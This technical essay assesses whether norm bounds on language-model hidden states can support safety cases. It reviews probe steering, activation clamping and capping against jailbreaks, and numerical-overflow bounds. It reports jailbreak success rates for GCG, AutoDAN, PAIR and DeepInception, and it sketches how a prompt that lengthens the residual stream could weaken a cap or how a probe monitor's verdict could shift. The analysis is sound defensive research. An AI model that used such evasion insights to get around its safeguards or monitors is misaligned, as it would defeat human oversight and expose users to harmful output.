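*Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines a *safety case* as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, institute researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues name three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two.

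Safety cases come from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to British nuclear power in 1965. AI developers are only starting to adopt them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an aspiration. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

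Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for attaching evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. It is easy to make the same mistake with norm bounds. For example, a safety case might claim that a model will not help anyone build a weapon, and offer as evidence a proof that the model's output entropy never falls below 0.5 nats. Even if the proof is correct, the case still needs an argument that a model with that much entropy could not give the instructions.

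Feakins and colleagues also explain in the same paper why a bound would be worth having. They object that AI safety cases mostly rely on tests having found nothing wrong. The safety case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of it. A bound built into a network's architecture would be evidence of the engineering kind.

### Five tests for a bound

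A bound has to pass five tests to support a safety case:

1. It holds for every input in scope, including prompts that nobody has tried.
2. A developer can check its assumptions on the deployed weights, or an operator can check them while the model runs.
3. Its number is not vacuous at the size of a real model.
4. It survives the rescaling of the residual stream, which changes every norm in the stream but none of the outputs.
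5. The quantity it limits bears on the harm named in the claim.

| Bound | All inputs | Checkable | Not vacuous | Survives rescaling | Bears on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor at the last layer | Yes | Yes | No, about $10^{-21}$ nats in the example | Yes | Hardly |
| Null-space bound | Yes | Yes, on each input | Only for $\beta$ above about 0.967 | Yes, $\beta$ is a ratio | Hardly |
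| Whole-model Lipschitz bound | Yes | Yes | No, $10^{264}$ at ordinary accuracy | Yes, relative to distances between tokens | Partly |
| Margin certificate at the last layer | Yes, one radius per state | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a share of the length | Hardly |
| Feature-norm detection | No | No theorem to check | Informative, but only measured | No, needs a new threshold | Partly |
| Reasoning-norm theorem | No | Partly | No | The inequality does, a fixed threshold does not | Hardly |

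The null-space bound is less useful than it looks in the table. To apply it, an operator has to measure the final hidden state for the current input, and can then compute the exact probabilities from that vector and the unembedding matrix instead of bounding them. The bound would add something only if the architecture forced $\beta$ above the threshold on every input, but such a model could never assign 99% probability to any token.

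Rescaling the embeddings changes both the Lipschitz bound's certified radius and the distances between tokens, so the radius is meaningful only relative to those distances. The bound has some connection to harm, because if a model's answer to a prompt is safe, a guarantee that nearby prompts get almost the same answer would rule out some attacks. But at ordinary accuracy, the certified radius is far too small to reach any other prompt.

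The margin certificate passes the first four tests but does not protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. When an attacker writes a new prompt, the whole network computes a new final state, which can lie anywhere on the ellipsoid of normalized vectors, not just near the old one.

No theorem supports feature-norm detection, but a safety case can also use statistical evidence. A developer could report a detector's average error rate and argue that deployment will resemble the test. This argument is weak because error rates vary enormously between datasets. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also miss dangerous ones, because an attacker can make a harmful request in ordinary language.

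Even a better proof of the reasoning-norm theorem would not make it useful for judging harm, because a model may reason at length about a school maths problem or about breaking into a network.

### Why limits on single tokens do not limit harm

Entropy and confidence describe how a model spreads its probability over words, but harm depends on what the words mean. A model that has memorised the recipe for a poison may recite it with almost no entropy, and the same model may have high entropy when asked to name a kitten, though every option is harmless.

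A model can satisfy a high entropy floor and still give a harmful answer. Suppose that at every token of some dangerous instructions, the model splits its probability equally between two interchangeable words. It gives the dangerous instructions every time, even though the entropy is 0.69 nats at each token and no single wording of 200 tokens has a probability above $2^{-200}$, about $6\times10^{-61}$.

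An entropy or confidence limit offers more protection when the harm comes from the exact wording, as with a leaked password. If no token can have a probability above 90%, a sampled response reproduces a given 40-token key with a probability of at most 1.5%, but an attacker who can ask 100 times may still have a 77% chance of seeing it at least once. Lowering the temperature removes this protection.

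Small changes per token also add up over a long text. If a disturbance can change the next-token probabilities by at most $\delta$ in total variation, whatever the text so far, then the probabilities of whole texts of $n$ tokens can change by up to

$$1-(1-\delta)^n.$$

In the earlier example, moving the final hidden state by a distance of 1 allowed a $\delta$ of 0.245. At that $\delta$, the limit after ten tokens is 94%. Keeping the limit to 1% over 100 tokens requires a $\delta$ of about 0.0001, so the hidden state may move by only 0.0004 at each token.

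The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions. If each action has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance over 100 actions can be as high as 10%. A sequence can also be harmful even if no single action in it is. Reading a file of customer records and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that does one after the other may have leaked the records. A limit on each token or action does not rule this out, so the safety case needs a claim about the whole sequence.

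### LiSeCo

Some researchers try to constrain something more closely related to harm by working on the hidden state directly. They find a region or direction that seems associated with bad behaviour, then change the state whenever it enters that region or moves too far in that direction. Their proofs cover where the state ends up, but only experiments link that to the model's output.

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, call their method LiSeCo. At each layer, they train a linear *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state $x$ and estimates the probability that the text is toxic. With $w$ for the difference between the probe's two weight vectors, this estimate is $1/(1+e^{w\cdot x})$. It stays at or below a chosen limit $p$ exactly when

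$$w\cdot x \ge \log\left(\tfrac1p-1\right).$$

These states lie on one side of a flat wall. If a state is on the wrong side, LiSeCo moves it to the nearest point on the wall by adding

$$\theta = \frac{\log(\frac1p-1)-w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

For example, if the probe gives a toxicity of 50%, $w\cdot x$ is zero. With $\|w\| = 0.5$, lowering it to a limit of 10% requires a shift of length 4.4, and lowering it to 1% requires 9.2.

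LiSeCo's proof is sound and covers every prompt. After the shift, the probe's estimate is exactly $p$. The proof still holds after rescaling, provided the developer also rescales or retrains the probe. So LiSeCo passes the first four tests, and its value depends on whether the probe's estimate reflects the toxicity of the text the model then writes.

The evidence for that is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained the probes on 30,000 online comments with human labels. Averaged over layers, the probes correctly classified 89.6% of held-out comments for Pythia 6.9B, 87.2% for Llama 3 8B and 86.0% for Mistral 7B. They then took prompts that these models would normally continue with toxic text (25 for Llama and 37 for each of the others), applied LiSeCo, and had a separate classifier judge the new continuations.

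Stricter limits led to fewer toxic continuations. With a limit of 1%, Llama did about as well as a version trained to follow instructions. But the share of toxic continuations stayed below $p$ only in Mistral. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the separate classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, where it was not statistically significant.

Cheng and colleagues write that $p$ should in theory limit the share of toxic text, and they blame imperfect probes when it doesn't. The theorem would imply this limit only if the probe were *calibrated* on the shifted states, so that a fraction $p$ of the states with an estimate of $p$ led to toxic text. But the probe was trained on natural states, and LiSeCo produces artificial ones that sit exactly on the wall. Mistral's better result may also come from garbled text, which is rarely toxic. In the paper's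 worked example, the model's text broke down into strings of quotation marks at limits of 1% and 10%.

### Activation Boundary Defense

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, looked for the region that a jailbreak has to leave. They compared the last-token hidden states of more than 30,000 prompts. Harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks mostly lay outside it.

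Gao and colleagues also shifted the states of harmful prompts in random directions. Without a shift, the model refused over 99% of the prompts. When the shift was applied in the first layer, refusals fell sharply once its length reached 10 to 20. In deeper layers, it took a longer shift to produce the drop. They interpret the sharp drop as the edge of a safety boundary.

Their method, Activation Boundary Defense, replaces a coordinate $x$ of the hidden state by

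$$x' = \mu + \alpha\tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average coordinate on harmful prompts at that layer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings chosen by an automatic search. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the null-space ratio.) Close to $\mu$, the formula multiplies deviations by $\alpha\beta$, so it leaves ordinary coordinates alone only if that product is about 1.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every clamped coordinate stays within $\alpha$ of $\mu$ for any prompt. If the clamp covers all 4,096 coordinates of a state, the state stays within $64\alpha$ of the centre. This is a norm bound, but it confines the state to a box rather than to the cluster of refused prompts. Opposite corners of the box are $128\alpha$ apart, which leaves plenty of room for states that lead to harmful answers.

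The table gives the share of attacks that failed on a test set of 50 harmful requests. GCG and AutoDAN optimise the wording of a prompt, PAIR uses another language model to refine it, and DeepInception uses a fixed template.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, undefended | Vicuna-7B, clamped | Llama 2 7B, undefended | Llama 2 7B, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 98% | 100% |
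| PAIR | 30% | 76% | 72% | 92% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

In this table, the average success rate is 98% for Llama 2 but 69.5% for Vicuna, although Gao and colleagues summarise the results as an average of over 98%. They attribute Vicuna's lower figures to its weaker safety training, because the method can only return a state to a region where the model already tends to refuse. The attack used for tuning may also matter, since they tuned the clamp against a variant of GCG, and on Vicuna it worked far better against GCG than against the other three attacks.

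In Gao and colleagues' analysis of hidden states, the clamp raised the share of jailbreak states inside the region of harmful prompts from below 40% to 100%, yet more than half of the AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. A defence can therefore move every state into the intended region and still fail to stop the behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks, and they expect attackers to develop new attacks in response.

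### Activation capping

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) constrain a model's hidden state along a single direction. They had three language models answer questions in 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", and in their normal assistant persona. The direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the average hidden state in the normal persona minus the average over the roles. A model's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its normal persona.

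For an axis $v$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, *activation capping* changes the hidden state $h$ to

$$h' = h - \min(v\cdot h-\tau,\,0)\,v.$$

Despite the name, the formula sets a minimum of $\tau$ for $v\cdot h$. If $v\cdot h$ is −3 and $\tau$ is 2, the formula adds $5v$ to $h$, which raises $v\cdot h$ to 2. If $v\cdot h$ is already above 2, nothing changes.

The formula guarantees that $v\cdot h' \ge \tau$ at every token and for every prompt. It does not constrain thousands of other directions, and the layers after the last capped one can change the state again. The bound also applies to the raw residual stream, but the next block reads a normalized copy. If the normalization gains are one, the copy's component along $v$ is $\sqrt d\,(v\cdot h')/\|h'\|$. When $\tau$ is 20, a state of length 100 must have a component along $v$ of at least 20% of its length, but a state of length 400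 needs only 5%. A prompt that lengthens the stream could therefore weaken the cap without violating it. A threshold relative to the state's length would prevent this and, unlike a fixed $\tau$, would not need adjusting if the stream were rescaled.

Lu and colleagues chose the settings by trying different layers and thresholds on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. The best settings capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The threshold was the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded while the models answered in and out of character. These settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

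That is a large improvement for such a simple change, but many attacks still worked. Without capping, 65.3% to 88.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction leaves 26% to 35%. The models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked the harmful questions without a jailbreak. The 60% figure may also be slightly optimistic, since the researchers chose the settings by their results on these prompts.

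The axis is only loosely related to harm. Lu and colleagues measured a model's position on the axis in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A model could also do harm without leaving its assistant persona, for instance by writing malicious code for a user who presents it as routine work.

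Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test frontier models or models with reasoning turned on, and they doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole persona. The jailbreaks came from an existing dataset, so nobody had designed them to defeat the cap. A signal that works on ordinary inputs may fail against an adversary who searches for exceptions.

### Numerical errors

Norm bounds are more useful when the claim is about the size of numbers. Developers often train and run models with low-precision numbers to save time and memory. A common 8-bit format cannot represent anything above 448, and an attention score over that limit produces invalid values that can ruin a training run.

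Emadi (2026), in *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, prevents this with a bound on the weights. Normalized vectors have length about $\sqrt d$, so no attention score can exceed

$$\|Q^\top K\|\,\frac{d}{\sqrt k},$$

where $k$ is the number of entries in a query. For a width of 4,096 and $k = 128$, this is 362 times the largest singular value of $Q^\top K$. The software can divide all scores by a suitable factor before converting them to 8 bits. The usual method chooses this factor from the scores in recent training steps, so it can fail when a developer loads a finished model and there is no history yet.

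This bound passes all five tests, because overflow is the damage that the claim is about. However, setting the limit for the worst case wastes most of the format's range. Emadi also proves a probabilistic version, which assumes that normalized vectors point in random directions. For Mistral 7B and texts of 1,024 tokens, it allows a limit of 3.5% of the worst case with at most a one-in-a-million chance of overflow. Real vectors are not random, though. In Mistral, they typically had 1.54 times as much energy as random vectors would in the directions that matter for attention, and 3.74 times as much in the first layer.

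With the conservative factor, no overflow occurred in any of the models tested, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 70B, in situations where the usual method failed. The factor reduced MMLU accuracy to 28.7%, compared with 32.6% for the usual method. A version that adjusts the factor once to observed scores reached 32.7%, but its limit is based on measurement. Emadi separates the theorem from the observations, as a safety case should.

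The last-layer margin supports a similar claim about *quantization*, which means rounding a finished model's weights. Suppose a developer rounds the unembedding matrix, whose entries lie between −0.1 and 0.1, to 8 bits. Each entry changes by at most 0.0004. If the normalized state has length 64 and each row has 4,096 entries, no logit can change by more than 1.6. The gap between two logits can therefore shrink by at most 3.2, so a token at least 25 times as likely as every other token remains the most likely. The guarantee is conservative, since a typical logit changes by only about 0.015, but it is usable.

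The same kind of bound applies to small edits to that matrix. An edit whose largest singular value is 0.01 changes the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt2\times0.01\times64$, or about 0.9. Changes to earlier layers pass through the rest of the network, where the bounds again become too loose.

### Logit limits by design

A designer can also limit logits directly, without measuring any norm. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's model soft-caps its attention logits at 50 and its output logits at 30. A Hugging Face copy of the newer Gemma 4's configuration still lists an output cap of 30.

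The output cap in Gemma 2 has a substantial effect on the logits. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examined hidden states halfway between those of two prompts and found that the raw logits of the candidate answers had a median size of 42, which is 1.4 times the cap of 30. The cap reduces a logit of 42 to 26.6. At that point, the slope of the tanh curve is 0.22, so a further small change in the raw logit has less than a quarter of the effect it would have without the cap. However, a cap of 30 still allows the model to make nearly certain predictions.

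Limits on attention logits mainly help with training. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) describes normalizing queries and keys as a simple and effective way to prevent large logits that also permits higher learning rates. If the query and key vectors each have 128 entries and gains of one, no attention logit can exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. A developer can verify this limit from the code and the gains, and it holds for every prompt. It supports the claim that exploding attention logits will not make training fail.

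### How much noise a probe can tolerate

The formula behind LiSeCo also gives an exact certificate for any linear probe that monitors a model. The distance from a hidden state to the probe's wall is

$$\frac{\big|\,w\cdot x-\log(\frac1p-1)\big|}{\|w\|}.$$

A change to the state can alter the probe's verdict only if it is at least as long as the distance from the state to the decision boundary. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when it estimates toxicity above 10%, which happens when $w\cdot x$ falls below 2.2. If $w\cdot x$ is 8 and $\|w\|$ is 0.5, the state is $(8 - 2.2)/0.5 = 11.6$ from the boundary. Rounding errors of 1% move a state of length 100 by only 1, so they cannot trigger a false alarm.

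An operator can compute this distance for every token with very little computation, and can claim that switching to cheaper hardware will not change the monitor's verdicts as long as the resulting errors at the probed layer are smaller than the distance. This claim covers only the stability of the verdicts, since a probe with the accuracy that Cheng and colleagues measured would still misclassify 10% to 14% of comments, and rounding errors might not change those verdicts either.
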